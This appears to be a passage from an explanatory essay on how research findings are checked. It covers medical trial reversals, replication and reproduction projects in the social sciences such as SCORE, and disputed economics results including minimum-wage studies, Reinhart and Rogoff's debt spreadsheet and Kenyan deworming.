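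One explanation for the conflict with earlier studies is that women who chose hormones were already wealthier and healthier, and would have had fewer heart attacks anyway. Randomisation removes that difference. Another explanation is age. Women usually start hormones around menopause, at about 50, but the average participant in the trial was 63. Oestrogen might protect healthy arteries but harm diseased ones, in which case both sets of results could be correct for the women studied.

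Prescriptions fell sharply after 2002 among women of all ages, including those in early menopause. In 2003 the FDA added a boxed warning, its most serious kind of alert, to the labels. It reversed much of that warning more than two decades later, after a review. *Six menopausal hormone therapies receive first round of FDA‑approved label updates* (Epocrates, 2026) reports that the review included a reanalysis of women who had started hormones within ten years of menopause. In February 2026 the FDA approved new labels for six products, removing heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed warning. It did not ask companies to remove heart disease and breast cancer from the less prominent warnings further down the label.

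The case for early treatment is plausible but less secure than the original result. Drug Topics' *FDA Removes Black Box Warning on 6 Menopausal Hormone Therapy Products* (2026) cites evidence of fewer deaths among women who start treatment before 60 or within ten years of menopause. But splitting a trial by age leaves far fewer heart attacks in each group and gives analysts more comparisons to choose from. The Medical Letter (2026), an independent drug bulletin, says that the new labels will probably increase use among younger women and that long-term safety data on the common products would be welcome.

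A new trial could settle the matter, but it would be very expensive. If 2% of women in their early fifties would have a heart attack during the trial without hormones, and hormones reduced that to 1.6%, investigators would need about 35,000 participants, more than twice as many as the 2002 trial had.

### How often trials contradict established practice

A medical reversal occurs when a randomised trial finds that an established practice is no better than an older or simpler one. *A Decade of Reversal* (Vinay Prasad and co-authors, 2013) counted reversals in ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A larger search, *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, including Prasad, 2019), found 396 reversals among 3,017 trials. Many of those trials tested new treatments, so the more useful denominator is the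 1,644 that tested established practices. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* counted reversals in leading cancer journals.

| Search | Studies of established practices | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and co-authors, one general journal, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues, three general journals, 2003–2017 | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
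| *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

These shares do not mean that a quarter of medicine is useless, because investigators are more likely to test practices they already doubt, and leading journals may prefer surprising results.

The evidence for some of the reversals is also weak. One comes from a trial of breast screening for women in their forties, in which the screened group had 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer. The result was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval ran from a 34% reduction to a 4% increase, so the trial did not rule out a large benefit. Another, on the sleeping pill zopiclone, is based on 16 patients who took the drug and 12 who took a placebo. To check each reversal, Herrera-Perez and colleagues looked for systematic reviews, which gather all the trials on a question.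 Reviews confirmed 53% of the 396 reversals. For the rest, the review was inconclusive or did not exist.

### RECOVERY and the conditions for fast answers

During the COVID-19 pandemic, British investigators ran RECOVERY, a trial of treatments for hospitalized patients, with much less than the usual delay. It began recruiting in March 2020, nine days after the team submitted the protocol, according to *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*. Within 98 days, the team had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths by a third among patients on ventilators. The dexamethasone comparison included 6,425 patients, about ten times as many as an average phase 3 trial. The team also found that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many doctors were already giving to COVID-19 patients, did not help.

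RECOVERY's designers copied ISIS-2, a heart attack trial from the 1980s. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* explains that ISIS-2 succeeded because its organisers kept the work of enrolling a patient to a minimum, so that busy hospitals could take part. In RECOVERY, staff entered a few details in a short online form, and a computer assigned the treatment. They completed one more form when the patient died or went home, or after 28 days. National health records supplied much of the remaining data, as *Clinical trial results in context* describes.

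One team in Oxford coordinated the trial, which grew to include 177 British hospital organisations. Several drugs shared one comparison group, and the team could drop a treatment or add another without starting a new trial. The trial didn't use placebos, which saved the time needed to prepare them but meant that patients and doctors knew who was receiving which drug. That matters little when the outcome is death, but it would be a serious flaw in a trial of pain or depression.

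Much of this depended on circumstances that rarely occur together. Thousands of people with the same illness were arriving in hospital every week, and most of those who died did so within a month. Britain also had a national health service with linked records and a publicly funded network of research staff. The same system could recruit patients faster for a trial of the heart drug in the example, but would still have to wait two years to see who survived.

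Shared trials save time for slower diseases. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* uses data from one that tests drugs for ALS, a fatal nerve disease. Each drug takes about 3.1 years, compared with a typical 6.7 years for separate phase 2 and phase 3 trials. Part of that gain comes from combining the phases, which investigators can also do without a shared trial.

### Missing, altered and invented results

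Registration reveals that a trial exists, but it does not make anyone publish the results. *Publication of Results of Registered Trials With Published Study Protocols, 2011-2022* followed 308 trials whose investigators had registered them and published a protocol. By March 2023, on average more than six years after the trials' main completion date, 87 (28%) had no published results. Investigators had finished at least 44 of those 87. The share may be higher among all trials, because investigators who publish a protocol have already shown some commitment to openness.

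Trials with negative or null results also take longer to be published. In a review that Morris and colleagues cite, they took six to eight years, compared with four to five for trials with positive results. The lorcainide investigators ran their trial in 1980 but did not publish it until 1993, four years after CAST. Nine deaths on lorcainide against one on placebo was weak evidence, but publishing it earlier might have led someone to test similar drugs sooner.

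When a trial's primary outcome shows no benefit, investigators can also publish it with a more favorable secondary outcome presented as the main result, which is a form of p-hacking. In *COMPare* (2019), Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registry entries or protocols, and judged that 58 had misreported outcomes seriously enough to need a correction. Not every discrepancy was an attempt to mislead, but a reader who saw only the article could not tell which ones were.

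Fabrication is harder to measure. Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025), in *INSPECT-SR*, cite an estimate by the anaesthetist John Carlisle that 26% of trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* were untrustworthy. That figure comes from the 153 submissions for which Carlisle could examine individual patient data. Among the other 373, for which he had only summary tables, he identified about 1% as untrustworthy. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that most invented data look normal in a published article.

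Such trials affect treatment when reviewers pool them with sound ones. Wilkinson and colleagues also cite a study of 847 systematic reviews that included trials journals later retracted. Removing those trials changed the size of the effect in 16% of the pooled analyses and reversed its direction in about 8%.

The INSPECT-SR tool gives reviewers 21 checks to make before they include a trial in a systematic review. Reviewers look for retraction notices, signs that the trial did not take place as described, copied text, and implausible or impossible results. They then rate their concerns and leave out any trial with serious ones. The checks cannot separate fraud from honest error, and the developers warn against using them to accuse anyone. In testing, 37 of 40 users thought their judgements were reasonable, but that figure does not show how many fabricated trials they caught.

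The median assessment took 45 minutes, and the developers recommend that two people assess each trial independently. A review of 30 trials would therefore need about 45 hours of work before anyone analysed the results. The reviewers would also be working from published reports, in which Carlisle detected few problems. The developers are working on a version for individual patients' data, but it will help only when investigators share those data.

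## Reproduction and replication in the social sciences

Social science has no equivalent of the drug regulator, which can refuse to approve a drug until its maker has tested it in trials. A government or a newspaper can act on a single study as soon as it appears. Researchers who want to know how many of these findings are reliable have to organise the checks themselves, usually years later.

The best-known attempt is *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), by the Open Science Collaboration. Despite the title, the group carried out replications, repeating 100 studies from three psychology journals with new participants. While 97% of the original studies had reported a statistically significant result, only 36% of the replications did. Colin Camerer and co-authors then repeated 18 laboratory experiments in economics (2016) and 21 social science experiments from *Nature*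 and *Science* (2018). They got a significant result in the original direction for 11 of the 18 and 13 of the 21. Tyner and colleagues estimate that, across these and similar projects, about half of the replications succeeded and the average effect was about half its original size.

Most of these projects repeated experiments, which are often short and cheap. SCORE, the American programme that Tyner and colleagues worked on, also covered studies based on existing data, in fields from criminology to finance.

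### How SCORE chose its papers

The organisers drew 3,900 papers at random from 62 well-known journals, balanced by journal and by year from 2009 to 2018. They made 1,500 of these eligible for replication and looked for teams with the right expertise. Teams started work on 198 of the 1,500 and finished 164.

The sample was random at first, but the need to find teams made the selection depend on money, time and expertise. Psychology made up 25% of the eligible papers but 35% of the completed replications, while political science's share fell from 14% to 9%. A study that followed families for ten years was unlikely to be repeated. Such studies might be more reliable than average, because researchers take more care with expensive data, or less reliable, because nobody checks them. Tyner and colleagues say there are plausible arguments for both views.

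SCORE also tested only positive claims with statistical support, so its results do not apply to null findings or to research based on interviews.

The teams used the original materials where they could get them and registered their analysis plans in advance. Before the work began, independent reviewers checked each design, as did at least one of the original authors if any agreed to take part. The teams collected new data for 98 papers and, for the other 66, found existing data not used in the original study, such as another survey with similar questions.

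### What the replications found

Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) gave a statistically significant result in the original pattern. The figure is 49.3% when every paper has equal weight, so that each claim in a paper with four tested claims counts as a quarter. The percentage by claim is higher because papers with several tested claims tended to do better.

For 40.4% of papers, the replication found no significant effect. For another 9.7%, it found a significant effect in an opposing pattern.

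Effects also shrank, with the median correlation falling from 0.25 to 0.10, as mentioned earlier. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measurement that goes with variation in the other, so that share fell from about 6% to 1%.

Success rates by field ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but with only 24 economics papers and 13 education papers, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Psychology, the field best known for failed replications, had a rate of 49.0%, almost exactly the overall average.

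Replications succeeded at similar rates whether teams collected new data (48%) or used existing data (51%). But the median correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.11 with new data, and only from 0.13 to 0.10 with existing data.

### Three measures of success that disagree

For the 49.3% figure, a replication counts as a success if its result is statistically significant and shows the original pattern. This is one of the 13 measures that Tyner and colleagues applied.

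A made-up pair of studies, based on SCORE's medians, shows how the measures can disagree. The original study has 206 participants and finds a correlation of 0.25. The replication has 545 participants and finds 0.10. The table also shows the case where the replication finds 0.05.

| Measure of success | Papers that passed in SCORE | Replication finds 0.10 | Replication finds 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
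| The two studies pooled together give a significant effect (meta-analysis) | 74.8% | Pass | Pass |
| The replication is significant in the original pattern | 49.3% | Pass | Fail |
| The original effect lies inside the replication's 95% confidence interval | 28.6% | Fail | Fail |

If the replication's correlation is 0.10 among 545 people, its p-value is about 0.02, so the result is significant. Its confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with its data, runs from about 0.02 to 0.18. This range excludes 0.25, so the replication fails on the strictest measure. If the replication's correlation is instead 0.05, its p-value is about 0.24, but the pooled correlation is about 0.11 and clearly significant.

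Meta-analysis is the most generous measure of replication because it counts the original result as part of the evidence. That makes sense if journals publish whatever researchers find, but if they mostly publish positive results, the original estimate is probably too high, and including it biases the combined estimate upward.

The confidence-interval measure has the opposite fault. It treats the original estimate as exact, so a replication that finds a much stronger effect fails, as does one that finds a weaker effect. A larger replication is also more likely to fail, because its narrower interval is more likely to exclude the original estimate.

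A replication can be statistically significant even when it finds a much smaller effect than the original study did. With 5,450 participants, a correlation of 0.03 would count as a success, though it is about an eighth of the original. Significance is still the measure closest to how researchers judge replications in practice. When SCORE's teams judged for themselves whether a finding had replicated, they almost always agreed with the significance test.

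The best measure of whether a replication succeeded depends on what the reader needs to know. A psychologist testing a theory may care only whether an effect exists. A school deciding whether to pay for tutoring needs to know how large the benefit is, so a replication that finds a significant effect less than half the original size is only a weak success for the school.

### Sample sizes for smaller effects

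The rule of thumb given earlier for correlations slightly overstates the sample needed. A more exact formula for 80% power is

people needed ≈ (2.8 / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

and r is the correlation. For r = 0.25, z is 0.255 and the study needs about 120 people. For r = 0.10, z is 0.100 and it needs about 780.

SCORE's teams planned their studies around the original effects and had a median power of 99.6% to detect them. But if the true correlation is 0.10, a replication with 545 participants has only about a 65% chance of detecting it, and many readers would take a failure to detect it as a refutation.

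The original study, with 206 participants, has only a 30% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.10. Its result is significant only if the observed correlation is about 0.14 or more. Among studies of this size that reach significance, the average correlation would be 0.18, so selection for significance explains about half of the fall from 0.25 to 0.10 in this example. Real studies vary widely in size, and smaller ones would exaggerate the correlation more.

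### Why replications fail

When a finding fails to replicate, the original researchers often reply that the new study changed something that mattered. A tutoring programme that helped pupils who had missed months of school might do nothing for pupils who had attended every day. SCORE's results give this explanation some support. If an effect is zero, chance will produce a significant result in the opposite direction only 2.5% of the time, but this happened for 9.7% of the papers in SCORE. Some replications must have found a different relationship from the original, because the setting mattered or because something distorted one of the two studies.

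Changes in setting are less convincing as a general explanation. They should strengthen some effects and weaken others, but Tyner and colleagues found a smaller effect in the replication for 80% of the papers where they could compare sizes. Defenders of this explanation could answer that researchers choose settings where they expect a strong effect, so most changes would weaken it. If findings simply went out of date, older papers should have replicated less often. Tyner and colleagues found no significant link between publication year and replication success, although ten years is a short period in which to look for one.

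Failed replications are also commonly blamed on poor work by the second team. SCORE's advance reviews, registered plans and use of original materials make this less likely, but some teams may still have carried out their plans badly. About 14% of the replications had less than 75% power to detect even an effect of the original size. Earlier evidence suggests that better designs would turn few failed replications into successes. *Many Labs 5* (2020), by Charles Ebersole and co-authors, repeated ten replications from the 2015 psychology project whose designs the original authors had criticised. Experts reviewed and revised the designs first, but the effects were about as small as before.

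Regression to the mean would shrink effects in replications even if the original and replication teams both did everything right. An unusually strong effect is often partly due to chance, and the next study is unlikely to benefit from the same chance. SCORE tested only positive results, so its sample was bound to include some that were inflated this way. To see how much this selection mattered, the researchers extracted every claim from 200 papers, significant or not, and estimated that 89.6% were significant. SCORE's rule therefore excluded only about a tenth of published claims, so most of the selection must have happened earlier, when authors and journals decided what to publish.

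The remaining explanation for a failed replication is that the original finding was false. SCORE's results cannot establish this for any single paper, but the overall success rate puts rough limits on how often it happened. If replications succeed 2.5% of the time for false findings and 99.6% of the time for true ones, a success rate of 49.3% implies that 48% of the original findings were true. If real effects are much smaller than published, and replications of true findings succeed only 65% of the time, the same success rate implies that 75% were true. These figures assume that all replications of true findings had the same chance of success, and they count any nonzero effect as true, however small.

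Another of the 13 measures, known as "small telescopes", tests whether the replication rules out any effect that the original study would have had at least a one-in-three chance of detecting. The replication did so for about 31% of papers. There may still be a tiny effect in those cases, but the original study was too small to provide good evidence of it.

### Rerunning the original analysis

SCORE also tested whether analysts could reproduce the published numbers from the original data. For *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) looked for the data from 600 of the sampled papers in the articles, in online archives and on the authors' websites. If they found no data, they emailed the author.

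Data were obtained for only 24% of papers. The share was highest in political science (54%) and economics (39%), and lowest in education (3%). For some of the other papers, analysts could rebuild the dataset from a public source such as a census.

The Center for Open Science reports that, of the 143 papers analysts tested, 54% reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately. "Approximately" means effects came within 15% of the published figures and p-values within 0.05. The margin for p-values is generous, because a change from 0.03 to 0.07 would pass even though the result would no longer be significant.

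Whether a paper reproduced depended heavily on what its authors had shared. With both data and code, 77% of papers reproduced precisely and 91% at least approximately. When analysts had to rebuild the dataset, those figures were 11% and 38%. Papers with data but no code were in between, at about 43% and 73% in the accepted manuscript, though there were only 22 of them.

Code helps because articles leave out many small decisions. Researchers studying tutoring might write that they excluded pupils with incomplete records, without saying whether one missing test made a record incomplete. An analyst who guesses wrong will get different numbers even if the paper contains no mistake. The comparison does not prove that sharing makes research more accurate, since careful researchers may also be more willing to share.

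Miske and colleagues could at least approximately reproduce only 17.5% of all 600 papers, including those with no available data. That is the share of the literature an outsider can verify. The 74% rate among papers with available data is a better guide to how accurately papers report their results, although those papers may be better than the rest.

Journal rules can affect how often a paper's data are available. Miske and colleagues found data for 16% of papers in journals with no sharing or checking rules, and for 66% in journals that required both data and code. WesternU reports that the share of the 62 journals requiring data rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% in 2025, so newer papers may be easier to check.

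### Other reasonable analyses

In the SCORE robustness study by Aczel and colleagues, about a quarter of the reanalyses did not support the original conclusion. The Center for Open Science reports that nearly all of those that did not found no effect or were inconclusive, and that only 2% of all reanalyses found the opposite.

The analysts agreed much less about the size of effects. Only 34% of reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the published result, and 57% came within 0.2. In the tutoring example, where the published gain is 3 points, the narrower range runs from about 2.3 to 3.8 points. The wider one runs from 0 to 6, so it includes a finding that tutoring had no effect.

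The Center for Open Science reports that Abatayo and co-authors combined evidence from across SCORE and found only weak relationships between different measures of credibility. A quick reproduction is therefore a poor guide to whether a finding will hold up in new data.

### The Institute for Replication

Abel Brodeur, the economist whose studies of p-hacking appear above, founded the Institute for Replication in late 2021, according to the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, which has supported its work. Despite its name, the institute mostly does reproductions and robustness checks. Many take place at "replication games", one-day events where teams of three to five researchers examine a paper in their own field. Each team chooses its paper from a short list about three weeks beforehand, studies the data and code, and writes a report after the event. The institute sends the report to the original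 authors and publishes any reply with it.

*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026) covers 110 articles published in leading journals in 2022 and 2023. More than 85% of the published claims were reproducible. When teams changed the analysis, 72% of significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction, and the median effect was 99% of its original size.

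That last figure looks much better than SCORE's, where effects fell by more than half, but the two projects tested different things. If a study happened to recruit unusually responsive pupils, every reanalysis of its data will include those same pupils, so only new data can show that the original sample was unusual.

The type of change also mattered. According to Brodeur and his co-authors, 78% of significant results held when teams changed how they measured the supposed cause, but only 45% held when they changed how they measured the outcome, a figure based on just 96 tests. When teams brought in new data, such as a later round of the same survey, 87% held. This is far above SCORE's 42.5% for economics, but it counts individual tests instead of papers, and SCORE excluded replications that mixed old and new data from its main results.

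The teams also found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies. Some authors had duplicated large numbers of observations, and others had mislabelled who received the treatment. A reproduction can miss such errors because rerunning faulty code gives the same faulty numbers. The teams found them by reading the code, but probably missed some because many authors had not shared their raw data or the code that cleaned it.

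These results probably overstate the reliability of economics and political science as a whole. All 12 journals required authors to share data and code, and most employed an editor to check them. More experienced teams also found lower robustness, so experts might have found more problems if they had examined every paper. On the other hand, teams chose their own checks and could have searched for ones that made a result disappear. The institute warns teams against this, and fewer than 4% of them said they had picked a paper because of a prior belief about whether its results would hold up.

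### What one check costs

Teams at the institute worked on each paper for an average of 13 active days. The standard deviation was 24 days, so a few papers must have taken far longer than the rest. At an assumed $400 a day, 13 days of one researcher's time would cost $5,200, and more if several team members worked each day. The institute relies largely on researchers who want to support open science and improve their own skills. By late 2025 it had held 80 events with more than 3,500 participants.

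A replication with new data adds the cost of finding and paying participants. If an online study pays each person $5, detecting a correlation of 0.25 requires about 120 people and $600 in payments, while detecting 0.10 requires about 780 people and $3,900. Staff must also obtain ethical approval, adapt the materials and write the analysis plan, which takes about as long for either sample. A year-long tutoring study would cost far more, because the team would also have to pay the tutors.

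Some studies cannot be replicated on demand, even with ample funding. An economist who doubts a study of how a recession affected school leavers cannot arrange another recession, so she has to look for one in a different country or an earlier decade, or wait for the next.

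## Policy outcomes as a check on economics

Economists often have to judge a claim by what happened after a government acted on it. If a state raises its minimum wage and its restaurants then cut staff, the restaurants might have done so anyway. Economists can't observe what would have happened if the wage had stayed the same, so they have to estimate it, and they can disagree about the estimate for decades.

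Other things change at the same time as a policy. California raised the minimum wage for large fast-food chains to $20 an hour in April 2024. The economist Michael Reich told Fortune (2026) that other policy changes may make the later data hard to interpret. The article cites a study in which private-sector employment in California fell 3.1% after the federal government stepped up immigration enforcement.

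Claims about whole economies have to rest on very few cases. There are only a few dozen rich countries, and they tend to go through the same wars and recessions. Some effects also take decades to appear. For example, nobody can find out whether a programme for five-year-olds raises adult earnings until the children have grown up.

### Difference-in-differences

Economists often use difference-in-differences to estimate what would have happened without a policy. They take the change in a place that adopted the policy and subtract the change over the same period in a place that did not.

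Card and Krueger (1994) used the method on fast-food restaurants in *Minimum Wages and Employment*. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 on 1 April 1992, while neighbouring Pennsylvania stayed at $4.25. Card and Krueger surveyed 410 restaurants in the two states shortly before the increase and again about eight months after. The table shows the average number of workers per restaurant, counting each part-timer as half a worker.

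| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.4 | 21.0 | +0.6 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.3 | 21.2 | −2.1 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +2.7 |

The estimated effect is a gain of 2.76 workers per restaurant, or 13%. Looking at the change within each state removes any lasting difference between the states, such as Pennsylvania's larger restaurants, and subtracting Pennsylvania's change then removes whatever affected both states equally, such as the time of year.

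The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the wage increase, employment in New Jersey would have changed by the same amount as in Pennsylvania. Most of the estimated gain depends on this assumption, because employment in New Jersey hardly changed. If it would have stayed the same without the wage increase, the effect was 0.6 workers, not 2.7.

Nobody can observe how employment in New Jersey would have changed without the new law, so critics usually attack the assumption that it would have changed as it did in Pennsylvania. Card and Krueger could test this assumption using New Jersey restaurants that already paid $5 or more, because the law barely affected them. These restaurants lost 2.16 workers on average, close to the 2.28 lost by Pennsylvania restaurants with figures from both surveys.

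The estimate was also noisy, with a p-value of about 0.04 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 5.4 workers. Even that range may be too narrow, because it treats the restaurants as independent, and a local slump in Pennsylvania could have affected all 79 restaurants there.

### Minimum wages and the choice of comparison

The standard model of a competitive labour market predicts that employers cut jobs when the minimum wage rises. David Neumark and William Wascher suspected that a telephone survey that had found the opposite in New Jersey was wrong. In *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*, they used payroll records from 230 restaurants in the surveyed chains and found that employment in New Jersey had fallen by 4.6% relative to Pennsylvania. For comparable restaurants, the survey data showed a 17.6% rise.

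The survey figures were also much noisier, and changes in employment varied three times as widely as in the payroll records. Card and Krueger had accidentally interviewed 11 restaurants twice in the first round, and the differences between the two sets of answers implied that about 30% of the variation in reported employment was error. Such errors make an estimate less precise, but they bias it only if managers in the two states made different mistakes.

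The *American Economic Review* published the critique in 2000, six years after the original article, together with Card and Krueger's reply (2000). Card and Krueger had obtained records that employers file for unemployment insurance, which showed slightly faster employment growth in New Jersey than in Pennsylvania, but the difference was small and mostly not statistically significant. They also found that the payroll sample's unusual growth in Pennsylvania came from the restaurants of a single Burger King franchisee. They concluded that the minimum-wage increase had little or no systematic effect on employment. The better data supported their original finding of no job losses but not the 13% gain.

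Economists then compared many states instead of two. In 2010 Arindrajit Dube, William Lester and Reich compared neighbouring counties on either side of state borders and found that minimum wage increases had little effect on restaurant jobs. Critics questioned whether neighbouring counties make better comparisons than distant places. Neumark and Wascher (2017), in *Reply to "Credible Research Designs for Minimum Wage Studies"*, argued that using nearby places for comparison does not change the results much anyway.

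A later round of the dispute shows how much an estimate can depend on the starting year. Dube, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Restaurant Employment, Minimum Wages, and Border Discontinuities*, used commuting areas that cross state lines to calculate the percentage change in restaurant employment for each 1% increase in the minimum wage. The result was −0.07 for the change from 2013 to 2019 and −0.71 for the change from 1990 to 2019.

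Restaurant employment in states that raised their minimum wages had already been falling behind employment in other states in the 1980s and 1990s, when minimum wages differed very little. A comparison that starts in 1990 therefore makes an older decline look like an effect of later wage increases. Dube and colleagues prefer event studies, which follow places for a few years around each increase and compare them only with places that had no increase. With this method they found no significant job losses.

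In *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026) accept event studies for the sake of argument and still find job losses. They reanalyse 138 minimum wage increases from an influential 2019 study that Dube co-wrote. That study measured jobs relative to population. If a higher minimum wage leads people to leave a state, jobs and population can fall together and the ratio will not change. When they held population constant, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez found significant job losses. But people may also have left for unrelated reasons, such as expensive housing, in which case dividing by population corrects a distortion.

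Faster data have not ended the argument over how minimum wages affect employment. *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the $20 wage had reduced employment by about 3.5% after two years. *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube, 2026) uses the same two government data sources, runs 32 versions of the analysis, and estimates that the law raised fast-food pay by about 7%. Given that increase, its employment results range from a 2% fall to a rise of nearly 2%. AI can now help write policy evaluations like these, but more estimates will not show which comparison is right.

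*Own-Wage Elasticity* (Dube and Zipperer, 2024) gathers results from 88 minimum wage studies. Among the 72 published in academic journals, the median estimate implies that job losses cancel about 13% of workers' potential extra pay. One economist can emphasise that at least half of the estimates are negative, and another that the typical loss is small. Neumark and Shirley quote published summaries that range from "just no evidence" of job losses to "considerable support" for them. More than thirty years after New Jersey's increase, economists have narrowed the range of plausible effects of moderate increases but still disagree about the right comparison.

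### Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a short paper on government debt. They studied 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009, grouping each country's years by its ratio of debt to GDP (annual economic output). Growth averaged 4.1% a year when debt was no more than 30% of GDP, and 2.8% when it was between 30% and 90%. When debt was above 90%, the economies shrank by an average of 0.1% a year.

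The paper came out as governments were deciding how quickly to cut the deficits left by the financial crisis. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) report in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* that the paper was the only evidence on debt and growth cited in Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan, which the US House of Representatives passed. They add that George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, and Olli Rehn, the European Commission's senior economic official, also cited the research. Governments had other reasons to cut spending, so it is hard to know whether any of them would have acted differently without the paper.

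Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, repeatedly failed to reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's numbers. According to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013), one of his professors, Robert Pollin, at first assumed that Herndon had made a mistake. Reinhart and Rogoff had posted their country data online, but not the exact series, years and methods behind the paper. They sent Herndon their working spreadsheet on 4 April 2013, and he and his professors posted a critique on 15 April. Reinhart and Rogoff published corrections in *Errata* (2013) on 5 May, three years after the paper but only a month after they shared the spreadsheet.

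Herndon and his co-authors identified three problems:

- A faulty formula left the first five countries in the alphabet out of the averages.
- The averages excluded some years just after the Second World War for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, all of which were in the high-debt group. New Zealand's economy grew by an average of 5% a year in its four missing years. The paper did include the United States in that period, when its economy was mostly shrinking.
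- Each country counted equally, however long it had been in the high-debt group. Suppose one country spends 20 years there and grows by 2% a year, while another spends a single year there and shrinks by 8%. The average of the two countries is −3%, but the average of the 21 years is about 1.5%.

With all three changes, average growth in the high-debt group was 2.2% instead of −0.1%. Reinhart and Rogoff accepted the formula error but defended their other choices. In *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism* they called the error "sobering" but said that it did not significantly affect the paper's central message. The formula error made only a small difference by itself, and most of the gap came from the weighting. They had a point about weighting, because 20 consecutive years in one country are not 20 independent tests of what debt does. But giving a single bad year the same weight as two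 decades makes the average very sensitive to that year.

The recalculation removed the collapse in growth above 90%, which had made the figure so useful to politicians, but it did not show that debt is harmless. The new average of 2.2% is still below the 2.8% that the original paper gave for countries with somewhat less debt. *Reinhart and Rogoff Release Errata*, a note from the Washington budget group CRFB, points out that the paper's median growth rates had also fallen, from 2.9% to 1.5%, though less sharply than its averages. The corrected spreadsheet also could not show whether debt slows growth or slow growth produces debt, since tax revenue falls and governments spend more in a recession.

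### Moving to Opportunity

Random assignment avoids much of the argument over which groups to compare, but it does not make effects appear sooner. In the 1990s, for its Moving to Opportunity experiment, the US government held a lottery among about 4,600 families living in public housing in very poor neighbourhoods. Winners could receive a voucher to rent a home in a less poor area. Evaluations over the following years, including a large one in 2011, found that adults who moved had better physical and mental health but no clear improvement in earnings.

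Later results were better for some of the children. *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2016) used tax records to follow them into adulthood. Those who were under 13 when their families moved earned more, were more likely to attend college and were less likely to become single parents. In the 2015 working paper, the gain in earnings was 31% for young children whose families used the vouchers. Children who moved as teenagers did slightly worse than they would have if they had stayed.

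The earlier evaluations were right about the adults, but they came too soon to measure the earnings of the children who benefited most. A child who moved at age five in 1996 was only 20 in 2011. The first children to reach working age were those who had moved as teenagers, so the early evidence on children's earnings came from the group that gained least. Enrolling ten times as many families would have made the estimates more precise, but the children who moved young would still not have been old enough for their adult earnings to be measured.

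The revision came about 20 years after the first moves. Splitting the sample by age raises the risk of a chance finding, as it did in the hormone therapy trial. But Chetty and colleagues found that the gains were smaller for children who were older when they moved, which fits other evidence that the number of childhood years spent in a better neighbourhood matters. This pattern makes chance a less likely explanation, although it comes from a single experiment.

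### Deworming in Kenya

In 1998 a charity began giving deworming pills to children at 75 primary schools in western Kenya. It introduced the treatment in stages, so schools that started later could serve as a comparison. Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer reported in 2004 that the programme had reduced absence from school by about a quarter. They also found benefits for untreated children, including those at nearby schools, because treated children spread fewer worms.

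Epidemiologists in London published two reanalyses in 2015, using data and code from Miguel and Kremer. The first corrected several errors, including one in the code that counted neighbouring schools. After the correction, attendance at treated schools was still higher, but most of the evidence of benefits for schools several kilometres away disappeared. The second used methods more common in medical trials, including separate analyses of the programme's two years, and found weaker evidence that attendance had improved. Miguel and Kremer accepted the coding error but argued that splitting the data reduced statistical power. The correction came 11 years after the original paper, and the two sides still disagreed about how strong the remaining evidence was.

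Meanwhile, Miguel, Kremer and others were following the pupils into adulthood. *Twenty-year economic impacts of deworming* (Hamory, Miguel and colleagues, 2020) reports an effective tracking rate of 84%. People who had received two or three extra years of treatment spent 14% more on consumption and earned 13% more per hour. The researchers estimated an annual return of 37% on the money spent. The pills are so cheap that the programme could be worthwhile even if the true benefit were much smaller.

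The team registered an analysis plan, but the estimates were not very stable. An earlier version, *The Twenty Year Economic Impacts of Deworming in Kenya* (Kremer 2020), reported a 10% gain in consumption. Most of the effects were among men and older participants. It is also unclear how the pills could have had such a large effect, since the original study found no improvement in test scores.

The follow-up could not settle the dispute over attendance, because it measured a different outcome. It also followed pupils from the same schools, so it was not an independent replication. If the schools treated first happened to be in areas with better prospects, their pupils might have attended more often and earned more as adults even without the pills.

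### Better evidence and the problem of transfer

Economists widely agree that their evidence is better than it was in the early 1990s. They run more field experiments, which test policies on real families, schools or firms. They also use more administrative data, the records that governments and employers already keep for purposes such as tax. These records cover far more people than a survey could, and economists can use them to follow people for decades without relying on anyone's memory.

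Journals have also tightened their rules. The American Economic Association, which published both the New Jersey study and Reinhart and Rogoff's paper, appointed a data editor in 2018. The editor's team checks data and code before publication. Such a check could have made Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet available three years earlier. But rerunning the faulty formula would have given the same −0.1%, so somebody would still have had to read the formulas and ask why some countries and years were missing.

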